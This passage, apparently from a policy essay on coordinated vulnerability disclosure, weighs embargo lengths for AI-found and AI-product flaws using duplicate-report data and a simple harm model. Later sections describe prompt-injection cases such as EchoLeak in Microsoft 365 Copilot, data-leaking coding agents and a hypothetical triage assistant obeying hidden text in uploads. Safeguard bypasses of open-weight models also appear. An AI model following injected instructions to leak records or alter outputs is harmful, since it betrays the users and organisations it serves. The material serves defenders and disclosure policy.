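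The counts also cover different lengths of time. RAND's covers a full year, but a flaw in Chrome's records could be reported again only until it was patched. If Google had left every flaw open for a year, the Chrome rate would have been higher than 10.8%, so it is slightly misleading for Herr and colleagues to call their figures annual rates.

Even two studies of the same product can disagree. Herr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of duplicate discovery for Chrome was 4.6%, less than half the rate they found. Both 2017 studies were also part of a political argument about whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying. Schneier had favoured publication for years before he helped to count duplicates, and RAND got its data from a group that profits from secrecy. Herr and colleagues published their data, so anyone can check their count, but RAND's data are still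 private.

In this period, roughly one serious flaw in eight had a second honest finder before the patch. The share was higher for popular products and easy bugs, and lower for flaws that only specialists could find.

### What maintainers saw in 2026

All of those figures predate language models that can search code for flaws. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, opened the oss-security debate that April by describing a flood of reports from researchers using these models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find the same flaws, and to stop pretending that an embargo served any purpose.

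Several maintainers reported that different people were finding the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026) wrote that Samba, an open-source system for sharing files between computers, was getting "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. Bagnall added that each invalid report had so far been wrong in a different way.

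The most far-reaching proposal came from Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system. In early May he proposed that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should count as public. He wrote that such a bug "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET". Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, an email exchange about the kernel's reporting rules, called this "only 99.9% true". Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, had seen up to three reports of one issue within two days. But Tarreau had also used such tools to find bugs that nobody else had found, and thought that luck and skill in guiding the tool both mattered a great deal.

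Tarreau wanted to leave room for such exceptions but couldn't work out how to word one, because most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. The text he submitted three days later has no exceptions. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, even if they have good reasons to think it isn't, because in the security team's experience these bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

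Even so, the rule is to describe the bug in public but keep back the reproducer, which is the program or list of steps that triggers it, and mention that maintainers can ask for it privately. Someone who is unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security team should report it privately.

This is valuable evidence because the kernel's maintainers see every report and changed their policy in response. But they had other reasons to like the rule. Torvalds had long disliked secret handling of bugs, and he complained in the same message that his inbox was a disaster. Making reports public reduces the work of a small team. According to the documentation, most of what the security team receives turns out to be ordinary bugs, so some of the duplicates may concern bugs that no attacker would want.

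Bagnall's "maybe a third" is also weaker evidence of a change than it seems. It is more than twice the 12.7% from 2017, but that figure covered mainly the most serious flaws, and Bugcrowd's rate for its second tier was already 28% at that time. Samba may have had a high rate before anyone used a language model, and Bagnall gave no earlier figure. The evidence of a change is better for the kernel, because Tarreau wrote that duplicates had "exploded" within a few weeks.

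### Why shared tools produce shared finds

Two researchers are plausibly more likely to find the same flaw if they use the same AI model, even if nobody has measured the increase properly. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each researcher finds ten. If they search at random, the second researcher has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of finding any particular flaw on the first one's list. If they both use a model that can find only 50 of the flaws, and each still finds ten, that chance rises to 10 in 50, or 20%.

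This is Ozment's point about similar tools, and it means that flaws are not found in the random order Rescorla's estimate depended on. It also limits what we can conclude from the maintainers' experience. The other 950 flaws are no easier to find than before, so a researcher who found one of them through weeks of unusual work may well be the only person who knows about it, as Tarreau suspected.

Stanley also suggested that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a model that has helped one person find a flaw might find it faster for the next. Stanley presumed this and gave no example. The same model giving similar answers to similar questions is enough to explain duplicates found on the same day, and retraining a model takes much longer than a day.

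Attackers can use these tools too. If they use the same models on the same programs, their findings will overlap with those of honest researchers for the same reason. The overlap will be smaller if they use other methods or target products that those researchers ignore.

### Anand's case against the 90-day window

In April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online store that let anyone complete a purchase without paying. He learned from the reply that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

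Anand argues that the 90-day window rests on four assumptions: the finder is probably alone, anyone else who finds the flaw will take a while, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. He thinks AI has made all four false. He cites the eleven reports against the first two and exploits built quickly from public fixes against the last. He also asks how many people found the store's flaw and said nothing. If some of them are criminals, a 90-day embargo gives them 90 days to steal. He wants vendors to fix critical flaws immediately and researchers to insist on the shortest possible deadline.

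The more people report the same flaw, the more likely it is that an attacker has found it too. If, for illustration, one finder in 20 would exploit a flaw and the rest would report it, there is a 5% chance that at least one attacker has found the flaw by the time the vendor receives its first report. By the eleventh report, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Nobody knows the true proportion of attackers, but many duplicate reports should worry a vendor whatever it is.

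The case is much weaker evidence about the average flaw. Anand told the story because it was extreme, and flaws with many finders existed before AI could search for them. The flaw with 11 duplicates in the 2017 data had one more finder than his. A shop that gives goods away is also an obvious target that anyone with a web browser can test.

His conclusion also goes further than his evidence. The store had known about the flaw for up to six weeks when he reported it. That is a reason to give such a vendor a much shorter deadline, and perhaps to warn it that an attacker may already be using the flaw, but it doesn't show that customers would have been safer if the first of the eleven had published the trick on the first day.

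### A finder who saw no duplicates

ROI AI (2026), writing to the oss-security list from an AI company's sales address, disputed that duplicates were common, saying it had seen "little evidence" of them. It had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services, and said that nobody there had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. In a later message, ROI AI complained that OpenStack had made one serious report public, and said it would never have sent the report if that had seemed likely.

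A sample of 12 reports is small, but it provides some evidence. If a third of flaws are reported exactly twice and the rest once, then three flaws produce four reports, one of which is a duplicate. The chance that someone who sends 12 reports never hits a duplicate is then 0.75¹², or about 3%, so OpenStack's rate may have been lower than Samba's. At the 12.7% rate from 2017, the same calculation gives about 24%, so 12 reports without a duplicate would not be unusual.

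The calculation assumes that OpenStack would have mentioned a duplicate. Stanley, who helped handle these reports, described the process as "bursting at the seams", so silence may only mean that nobody had checked. More generally, finders and maintainers disagree about how common duplicates are partly because the first person to report a flaw rarely hears about later reports of it. Someone who is usually first will see almost no duplicates, while the maintainer sees all of them.

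Both sides could accept ROI AI's suggestion to treat a duplicate as a sign that the flaw needs fixing sooner. In 2017, Herr and colleagues had similarly advised vendors with two equally severe flaws to first fix the one that people were more likely to find again.

### From honest duplicates to attacks

The rate of duplicate reports from honest researchers is an imperfect guide to how often attackers rediscover a flaw, and it may be too high or too low. Bounties draw researchers to certain products, and many will report any flaw that earns money or credit. An attacker needs only one working flaw and may settle for an old one that people haven't patched. These differences would make rediscovery by attackers rarer than duplicate reports among researchers. But attackers also concentrate on the most useful flaws, and they have good reason to hide the ones they find.

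Direct evidence is scarce. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already used one of the five serious flaws in the leak to carry out attacks. That means attackers rediscovered 20% of the flaws, but with only five cases the true rate could be below 1% or above 70%. Herr and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how typical the five were of the flaws the agency held.

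Records of real attacks suggest that the rate is low. VulnCheck's figure of 1.3% for AI-found flaws includes attacks that began after publication, so attacks by people who found the flaw during the embargo must be rarer, at least among attacks that somebody noticed. Honest finders may still often discover the same flaws as each other.

Even a detected attack doesn't always prove that the attackers found the flaw independently. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws before the patches came out. They might have found the flaws on their own, since Calif and OpenAI had each independently reported the cause of one, but they might instead have learned of them through a leak. The risk to users was the same either way. A shorter embargo would help against both rediscovery and leaks, whereas telling fewer people would help only against leaks.

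### What this means for flaws in AI systems

All of these counts are for ordinary software. Even the Linux rule, which covers flaws that AI tools find, concerns flaws in the kernel's code. A duplicate rate for Chrome or Samba doesn't necessarily apply to an AI product that follows instructions hidden in text.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as the same flaw. Suppose a second researcher extracts patient records from the triage assistant with a differently worded letter, and a third does it with invisible text in a photograph. All three researchers have found the same flaw if it is defined as "the assistant obeys text hidden in uploads", but defining it by the exact wording would make rediscovery almost impossible. It helps to ask whether one fix would stop all three attacks. Restricting the assistant to the current patient's record would stop the theft in every case, so they count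 as one flaw as far as the leak is concerned, even though a filter that removes white text from letters would stop only some of them.

The broader definition is the useful one, because an attacker doesn't need the researcher's wording. By that definition, most of Ozment's reasons for rediscovery apply to the triage assistant. Many people are looking for prompt injection, a well-known type of flaw. The product is new, and patients can give it text in only two ways. A 2015 simulation that Herr and colleagues cite also suggests that rediscovery is more likely in new software, with a rate of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for thoroughly tested software.

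Other facts make rediscovery less likely. The assistant is hosted, so an attacker can't run an AI tool over its code, and may need to be a patient to upload anything. Perhaps nobody else has tested this assistant, whereas thousands of researchers examine Chrome. But if few honest researchers are testing it, the vendor would receive few duplicate reports even if attackers had found the flaw, so a lack of duplicates would be weak evidence that they hadn't.

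Instead of guessing from averages, the researcher should ask the vendor, when reporting the flaw, whether anyone has reported it before and whether its logs contain other uploads with hidden text. If the product is hosted, the vendor can use its logs to detect directly whether an attacker has found the same flaw, which none of the studies could do. The vendor should search for every kind of hidden instruction, since an attacker will have used different words, and should say how far back its logs go. If it keeps uploads for only 30 days, it can't rule out an attack in the spring.

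## How the chance of rediscovery changes the decision

The vendor's logs can show whether an attacker has already used the triage assistant's flaw, but the researcher also has to consider whether an attacker will rediscover it in the weeks before the patch. A small model shows how likely that must be for publishing at once to do less harm than waiting. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a product like this one.

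### The model

| Input | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Harm per day when attackers have the flaw and all users are exposed | Left as L |
| r | Daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently | Varies |
| T | Days to a patch if the researcher keeps the flaw secret | 60 |
| P | Days to a patch if the researcher publishes at once | 20 |
| s | Share of users whom a warning protects | 0.3 |

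P is shorter than T because publicity makes vendors hurry. Based on the main study of that effect, publicity would shorten 60 days to about 25, so setting P at 20 tilts the comparison slightly towards publishing.

If the researcher publishes, attackers have the flaw from the first day. The warning protects 30% of users, and the other 70% stay exposed until the patch. The expected harm is

L × (1 − s) × P = L × 0.7 × 20 = 14L,

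which is as bad as 14 days of attacks on every hospital that uses the assistant.

If the researcher waits, harm starts only when an attacker finds the flaw, and it lasts from that day until the patch. The expected harm is

L × [T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r].

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and e^(−rT) is the chance that no attacker has found the flaw by day T. The chance that at least one has is 1 − e^(−rT). Dividing this by r gives the average number of days, out of T, before an attacker finds the flaw. Subtracting that number from T gives the average number of days under attack. With r = 0.01, for example, a 60-day wait averages 45.1 days before an attacker finds the flaw and 14.9 days under attack, so the average loss from waiting is 14.9L.

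L appears in both formulas, so the researcher can compare the two choices without knowing how much harm a day of attacks would do.

### The break-even point

The table uses RAND's figure of 5.7% a year and three higher rates. Publishing costs 14L in every row.

| r | Chance of hostile rediscovery within 60 days | Harm from a 60-day wait | Harm from a 20-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 (RAND) | 1% | 0.3L | 0.03L |
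| 0.0093 | 43% | 14L | 1.7L |
| 0.01 | 45% | 14.9L | 1.9L |
| 0.05 | 95% | 41L | 7.4L |

Publishing at once and waiting for the patch do equal harm when r is about 0.0093, which means a 43% chance that an attacker finds the flaw within the 60 days. If r is lower, waiting does less harm.

With these inputs, the published rediscovery rates are too low to justify publishing an average flaw at once. RAND's higher estimate of about 13% a year gives a loss from waiting of 0.7L. The 12.7% duplicate rate from 2017 counts honest finders, but even if all of them had been attackers who arrived within the 60 days, the loss would be 3.9L. The same assumption applied to Samba's "maybe a third" gives 10.7L. To justify publishing at once, the flaw has to be much easier to find than average, or the researcher needs evidence that attackers are looking for it.

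The result depends on how many people a warning protects. Suppose most hospitals would switch off uploads as soon as they read the notice, so s is 0.8. The loss from publishing is then only 4L, and publishing is better than waiting once the chance of hostile rediscovery passes 13%. But the vendor could also warn those hospitals privately. At r = 0.01, a private warning that protects the same 80% reduces the loss from a 60-day wait from 14.9L to 3L. If telling so many people doubled r to 0.02, the loss would be 5L, slightly worse than publishing. A private warning therefore helps most when the vendor can keep the list short or fix the flaw soon afterwards.

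The break-even daily rate also depends on how long the vendor takes to fix the flaw. Lbath and colleagues found typical repair times of roughly 40 days for Chrome and 110 days for the Zero Day Initiative's reports. If publicity cuts these times to a third, as it does in the example, the break-even rate is about 1.4% a day for the 40-day vendor and 0.5% for the 110-day one. The break-even chance of rediscovery over the whole wait is 43% for both, so it is easier to ask how likely an attacker is to find the flaw before this vendor fixes it than to ask for the daily rate.

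### Why a shorter deadline usually comes first

At r = 0.05, the better choice depends on how quickly the vendor can fix the flaw privately. An attacker will almost certainly find the flaw within 60 days, and waiting that long causes nearly three times as much harm as publishing. But if the vendor can fix it in 20 days, waiting causes 7.4L of harm, about half as much as publishing.

Each extra day of waiting gives attackers another chance to find the flaw, and lengthens the attack if they have already found it. When r is small, the harm from waiting is close to L × r × T² ÷ 2, so halving the wait cuts the harm to about a quarter. Herr and colleagues likewise wanted vendors to patch faster where others tend to rediscover flaws quickly.

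With P and s unchanged, waiting privately is better than publishing for up to about 420 days at RAND's rate, 58 days at r = 0.01 and 29 days at r = 0.05. If an attacker were certain to find the flaw on the first day, the limit would be 14 days.

But the vendor may miss a short deadline. Suppose r = 0.05 and the researcher publishes after 20 days without a patch. Users then suffer 7.4L from the wait and 14L from publication, a total of 21.4L. The 20-day deadline is still better than publishing at once if the vendor has at least a 53% chance of meeting it. The threshold is lower if the vendor has already done part of the work, because the patch would then follow publication in fewer than 20 days.

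The researcher should therefore ask the vendor what it can finish in 20 days. The vendor could first restrict the assistant to the current patient's file to address the leak of records, then work on the altered ratings.

### When a secret attacker does less damage than a public exploit

In the model so far, one attacker finding the flaw does as much harm as every attacker having it. This exaggerates the harm from waiting. An attacker with a secret exploit may use it on only a few hospitals, partly because wide use would alert the vendor.

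If one secret attacker does a fifth of the damage of a public exploit, each day under attack adds 0.2L of damage. A 60-day wait then leads to at most 0.2 × 60 = 12L of damage, when the attacker finds the flaw on the first day. Publishing leads to 14L, so waiting does less damage even if rediscovery is certain.

Whether a fifth is realistic depends on the flaw. It is plausible if a spy agency saves the exploit for a few targets, but less so if a criminal can copy the records of every hospital that uses the assistant and then demand money from all of them. More than one attacker may also find the flaw, especially if it is easy to find. The advantage disappears if secret attackers together do more than 23% of the damage of a public exploit from the first day.

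A slow vendor can also cancel the advantage of waiting. An attacker who does a fifth of the damage per day can cause up to 22L of harm over 110 days. Publishing would be better if the publicity still brought a patch in 20 days, so the argument about secret attackers can't justify an open-ended wait.

### Turning duplicate reports into a daily chance

A vendor can estimate r from the reports it receives. In the case of the online store, Anand was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks. Ten other finders in 42 days is about 0.24 a day. The vendor multiplies this rate by the share of finders who are hostile to get r.

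If 1 finder in 100 is hostile, r is about 0.0024, and the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is 19%. If 1 in 20 is hostile, r is about 0.012 and the chance is 66%. The expected loss from a 60-day wait is 4.1L in the first case and 17.1L in the second. Waiting and publishing at once break even when about 1 finder in 26 is hostile.

Nobody knows which of these proportions is closer to the truth, so the vendor has to guess, and the decision about the online store depends almost entirely on that guess. The vendor can still use the number of reports to work out how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. With only one other report in 42 days, publishing at once would be better only if more than about 40% of finders were hostile.

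The eleventh finder also faces a harder choice than the first, because attackers have already had six weeks to find the flaw. If 1 finder in 20 is hostile, the chance that an attacker knows about the flaw when the eleventh report arrives is roughly 40%, and the harm from waiting another 60 days is about 34L. If 1 in 100 is hostile, the chance is about 10% and the harm about 9L. So a researcher who learns that many others have reported the same flaw should not automatically wait another 60 days.

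### What the model leaves out

**Correlated discovery.** The model uses one constant r for each flaw, but people who use similar tools find similar flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that introduced vulnerabilities. The best four each found about three-quarters of them. All eight together found only one more flaw than those four together, and all eight missed 23, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent. Almost everyone with such a tool will therefore find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

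An average r hides the difference between easy and hard flaws. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, with an r of 0.05, and attackers never find the other half. Using the average r of 0.025 gives an expected loss of 28.9L for a 60-day wait, but the expected loss is 41L for an easy flaw and zero for a hard one. Researchers should therefore base r on how hard the flaw was to find, using a high r if it took an afternoon with a popular model and a low one if it took months and an unusual method.

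A new model can also change r suddenly. In the same tests, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. So a flaw that a popular tool misses in the first month of an embargo can become easy to find in the second. The tests covered source code, so they don't show how large the jump would be for an assistant to which outsiders can only send text.

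In the model, no attacker knows about the flaw at the start, but in practice one may already have found it. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which zero-day attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That average includes only flaws that attackers used, so it shows how long such an attack can stay hidden, but not how likely one is.

Even a modest chance that an attacker already has the flaw matters more than RAND's rate of rediscovery. A 10% chance raises the expected loss from a 60-day wait from 0.3L to about 6.3L. At 23%, waiting is no better than publishing. Searching the logs can therefore change the decision more than a better estimate of r would.

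In the model, attackers use a published flaw at once, but in practice they have used only a small share of published flaws. If the chance that anyone would use this one were only 50%, the expected harm from publishing would be 7L, and the break-even chance of rediscovery would fall from 43% to 22%. The assumption of immediate use fits the doctored letter, which anyone can copy, better than a flaw that takes weeks to exploit.

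In the model, a patch protects everyone on the day it appears. That is roughly true of a hosted assistant, but Lbath and colleagues cite research in which patches for office software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Some of the harm to machines still unpatched occurs whether or not the researcher waited, so it affects the total harm more than the comparison between publishing at once and waiting. This harm is probably greater after early publication, because attackers already have a working exploit and don't need to build one from the patch.

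The patch may also fail to remove the flaw completely. In another study that Lbath and colleagues cite, this happened with about 7% of 4,080 security fixes. If a vendor under public pressure tests its patch less carefully, the true P is longer than 20 days.

**Unequal harm.** L is an average over all users, but a warning protects some groups far more than others. The 30% it protects might be large hospitals with security staff, while small clinics bear nearly all of the 14L. If those clinics' patients are also sicker or can't get care elsewhere, the model underestimates the harm from publishing.

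Harm also doesn't always build up evenly from day to day. An altered rating endangers new patients every day, so fixing the assistant sooner prevents harm. But if an attacker copies all the records on the first day, a faster patch can't undo the theft, and publishing harms 70% of users however quickly the vendor responds. Waiting is then better unless the chance of hostile rediscovery exceeds 70%, instead of 43%. The researcher therefore has more reason to keep a flaw secret if it leaks records than if it alters ratings.

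The model compares harm from one flaw, so it leaves out how the decision affects the vendor's future conduct. A vendor that has seen researchers wait indefinitely may invest less in security and answer the next report more slowly, which increases T. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020) describes work by the economists Nizovtsev and Thursby in which full disclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. They also suggested that the pressure from full disclosure could improve software in the long run. But an equilibrium isn't necessarily good for users, and a researcher who keeps to deadlines can create some of the same pressure with less harm to the people exposed today.

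### A model in which the vendor chooses

T and P are fixed above, but a real vendor decides how fast to work, partly based on its deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this decision. A body such as CERT/CC first sets a protected period, during which it keeps the flaw secret. The vendor then chooses when to release its patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor doesn't bear all of its customers' losses. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the flaw independently, and the chance of this rises over time.

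Without a deadline, the vendor usually patches later than would be best for everyone, so the coordinator should set a shorter deadline than the vendor wants. Neither publishing at once nor keeping the flaw secret forever is the best policy.

The simpler model can show why the best deadline lies in between. Suppose r is 0.01 and a vendor would take 60 days without pressure but could finish in 30. With no deadline, the total harm is 14.9L. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor finishes on time and the harm falls to 4.1L. With a ten-day deadline, the vendor can't finish, so the researcher publishes and leaves users exposed for another 20 days. The harm is then 14.5L, barely less than with no deadline. In this example, the best deadline is the shortest one the vendor can meet.

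Arora and colleagues also examined the case where some users can apply a workaround. Publication then does less damage, so the coordinator can threaten it more credibly and shorten the protected period. But this can leave society worse off, because the users who can protect themselves make early publication more attractive at the expense of those who can't. In the hospital example, good IT staff at large hospitals could lead the coordinator to set a deadline that is too short for small clinics.

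Most of the objections concern rediscovery. If it is as rare as Rescorla thought, a long wait does little harm and the model gives much less reason to press the vendor. Ozment thought it common enough to matter, but he complained that an early version of the model didn't include a comparison of the harm from early disclosure with the risk that attackers would rediscover the vulnerability. Researchers need this comparison most, but making it requires an estimate of r, which can't be derived from the theory.

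Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, whose rival model Ozment summarises, find that no single deadline is always best. The right one depends on how hard the patch is to make, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. When a flaw affects several vendors, no policy in their model can guarantee that all of them release a patch. If the hidden text also works on triage assistants from other companies, a single deadline may lead only one company to release a patch, which would leave the other companies' patients exposed.

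*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds an attacker who decides whether searching for a flaw is worth the effort. In this model, disclosure means that the vendor releases an update, which also reveals the flaw. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the attacker little effort. This reasoning resembles the break-even calculation, since secrecy protects little if attackers can easily find the flaw anyway.

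AI makes it easier to search for flaws. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that a disclosure deadline of the kind Arora and colleagues recommend works only under three conditions: attackers don't yet know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers find it, and users install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. They think AI is weakening all three, and propose that AI companies give defenders new models before releasing them to everyone. In the simpler model, this early access would shorten T before r rises. Their numbers come partly from a panel of language models asked to estimate what AI can do, so they support giving defenders early access more strongly than they support any particular number of days.

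The hosted triage assistant largely avoids the last of these problems because the vendor fixes it on its own servers. To address the other two, the researcher still has to ask the vendor to search its logs before agreeing to wait, and set a deadline shorter than the time an attacker is likely to need.

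## AI flaws that cannot be patched or that the vendor will not patch

A short deadline helps only if the vendor can patch the flaw before it expires. Nobody knows how to write a complete patch for some AI flaws, and vendors could patch others but decline to. A researcher who has waited 90 days without a patch may struggle to tell which is the case. The two call for different decisions, because publicity can persuade a vendor to write a patch only if the vendor knows how.

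### How much a missing patch matters

In the earlier hospital example, the vendor needed 60 days to patch the flaw in private or 20 after publication. Publishing at once did less harm than waiting if the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw was above 43%. Much of the benefit of publishing came from the earlier patch, and that benefit is lost when no patch will be made.

Suppose instead that no patch arrives for a year, whatever the researcher does. Publishing then does about 256L of harm (0.7 × 365L), because the warning protects 30% of users and attackers know about the flaw all year. Saying nothing does as much harm only if an attacker is about 96% likely to find the flaw within the year.

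If the vendor would ignore private reports all year but patch within 20 days of publication, publishing causes 14L of harm, as before. A year of silence is worse once the chance that an attacker will rediscover the flaw exceeds about 8%.

| What happens to the patch | Chance of hostile rediscovery above which publishing does less harm |
|---|---|
| It takes 60 days in private, 20 after publication | 43% within 60 days |
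| It never comes, either way | 96% within a year |
| It comes only if the researcher publishes | 8% within a year |

Researchers therefore have a strong reason to publish when a vendor refuses to patch a flaw, but a much weaker one when nobody can patch it. Whether to publish an unpatchable flaw also depends on how many people can protect themselves. If 80% of hospitals would switch off uploads after hearing of the flaw, the threshold falls from 96% to about 37%.

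When a flaw cannot be patched, a notice that explains the defence but not the exploit can protect the same people as full publication, and attackers still have to work out the exploit themselves. In this model, the notice therefore does less harm than full publication, even if it helps attackers find the exploit quickly.

### A hosted product

If the triage assistant's flaw were the simple bug in its web address, the vendor could fix it on its servers the same afternoon. Publishing that morning would expose every hospital and gain a few hours at most. The researcher should wait for the fix, then make sure the vendor tells the hospitals, which need to check whether anyone opened the wrong files.

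But a hosted product can also take months to fix. In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. An outsider could email an employee and make Copilot leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and found more problems in May. Aim waited until the flaw was fixed before publishing on June 11. Its cofounder, Adir Gruss, thought five months was very long, and said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

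*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, calls this "a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm". Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, but perhaps nobody would have attacked them anyway. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, most organisations were probably at risk, and customers could configure Copilot to ignore emails from outside. Some would surely have done so in January if the flaw had not been kept secret.

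Waiting was still reasonable. Aim's researchers had spent about three months analyzing Copilot, so an attacker was unlikely to find the flaw quickly. A public warning about outside emails would have helped attackers find it, and many customers would not have changed the setting. However, Microsoft could have privately recommended the setting to customers with especially sensitive data.

By June, customers had nothing to install, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* describes Microsoft's notice as published only for transparency. Other vendors had more to learn from it, since the same technique might work on their assistants, as Ravia (2025) warned in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Gruss hoped that publication would make these vendors "wake up", which suggests that many of them had heard nothing during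 the five months.

### Prompt injection

Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found, but Gruss told Goldman that removing the underlying weakness would require a fundamental redesign of AI agents. CyberScoop describes a similar case, in which Google fixed a prompt injection flaw that the security company Aikido had reported. That fix also covered only one product and left the general problem unsolved.

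Nobody can predict when research will produce a complete fix for prompt injection, so a researcher who waits for one before publishing has no end date. Waiting can still work if the aim is a particular restriction that the vendor is willing to add.

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, published flaws in AI products almost daily, most of them in agents that write and run code. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Its *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that vendors had fixed many of the flaws, and that the project also aimed to expose vendors that did not respond.

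According to Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (2025), Rehberger reported several flaws in the coding agent Devin to its maker, Cognition, on April 6, 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but did not answer repeated questions about a fix. He published after more than 120 days so that users could protect themselves. One of his main recommendations was to restrict Devin's internet access by default, which would make it harder for a hijacked agent to send secrets out.

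Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first half of the month and found "an alarming number" of flaws still unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of them would have made the tools much less useful. If he is right, vendors could fix many of the flaws they describe as unfixable, but don't want to lose that usefulness. For example, a coding agent is safer without internet access, but it can't look anything up. Vendors may reasonably decide that a feature is worth the risk, but their customers bear much of that risk and need to know about it to decide for themselves.

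Publicity doesn't always get such vendors to respond. The security company HiddenLayer reported a prompt injection flaw in Windsurf, another AI coding tool, on August 1, 2025. Later that month, Rehberger published several Windsurf flaws, including a very similar one that also leaked developers' secrets. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), the company sent Windsurf a second message on August 14, had received no reply by September 18, and published the flaw on October 17, 77 days after first reporting it.

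The researcher should split the report on the triage assistant by consequence, separating the leak of records from the altered ratings. The vendor can stop the leak by restricting access, so an ordinary deadline suits that part. The vendor can only make altered ratings rarer, for example by removing invisible text and sending every mention of chest pain to a nurse, and the researcher can set a date for those changes too. Waiting past that date achieves little because the remaining risk will stay in the product. Hospitals should hear about that risk even though they will never receive a complete patch.

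### An open-weight model

If the hospital runs the assistant on an open-weight model in its own building, waiting to publish gives the developer time to release a corrected version and companies that build on the model time to add their own restrictions. Waiting doesn't change the copies that attackers already have.

How much those copies matter depends on who the victim is. In a prompt injection, the attacker has to reach the hospital's own copy, which the hospital can replace or restrict. The researcher can so wait for the corrected version, warn the hospitals, and give them time to install it before publishing the details.

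An attacker who runs their own copy of a model will keep the old version, so a safeguard bypass will still work after the vendor releases a patch. If the bypass produces usable instructions for a biological weapon, publishing the exact input may never be safe. An embargo normally ends with a patch or a deadline, but in this case the researcher may have to withhold the input permanently.

Withholding a jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model may achieve less than it seems to, because anyone with the model's files and some skill can retrain it to stop refusing. Withholding the prompt mainly stops people who can only copy text. The researcher can still report that the safeguards fail, how often, and on what kinds of request. That helps companies decide whether to use the model, and helps the developer and its critics judge whether the next one should be released the same way.

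### A flaw shared by several vendors

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025 and that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. A flaw in MCP therefore affects many companies that had no part in designing it.

In spring 2026, the company OX Security published what it considered such a flaw in Anthropic's protocol MCP. MCP can start programs on the computer where it runs, and in many products an outsider could influence which program it started. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, called the behaviour "expected", and said developers who use MCP were responsible for checking what they pass to it. Anthropic did not object when OX Security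 announced that it would publish.

Anthropic and OX both have a case. This part of MCP exists to start local programs, so Anthropic can't remove the behaviour without breaking legitimate products. But OX argues that the official software kits could allow only approved commands, which would protect every project built on them without each needing its own check. OX sells protection against this problem, so its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations calls for some caution.

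After Anthropic refused to change the protocol, OX had no reason to keep waiting for that change, but it still had reason to wait for the companies that use the protocol. It sent more than 30 private reports to individual projects. Of the ten products in its published list, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and OX marked the other six only as "reported". Users of those six now know to be careful, but attackers can read the list too. It would be fairer to judge OX's decision by how long each project had to respond, because the projects would probably never all have been ready at once.

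Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that had the same difficulty. The team told several companies about an attack that worked on many commercial language models, but it received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

Telling every affected company is also a lot of work. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with seven to 53 fields. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators and security researchers. People who receive reports said it was critical to know whether the reporter had already published or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

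Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting AI flaws, with six required questions. It produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and can send it to the developers, coordinators and databases the reporter chooses. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the team changed the form in response. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

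A report is easy to send to many vendors, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The researcher should first test which products the flaw affects, then tell those vendors at about the same time and give them all the same publication date. Otherwise, attackers will learn of the flaw from the fastest vendor's announcement while the slower vendors' customers are still waiting for their vendors to act.

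### A vendor that calls the flaw out of scope

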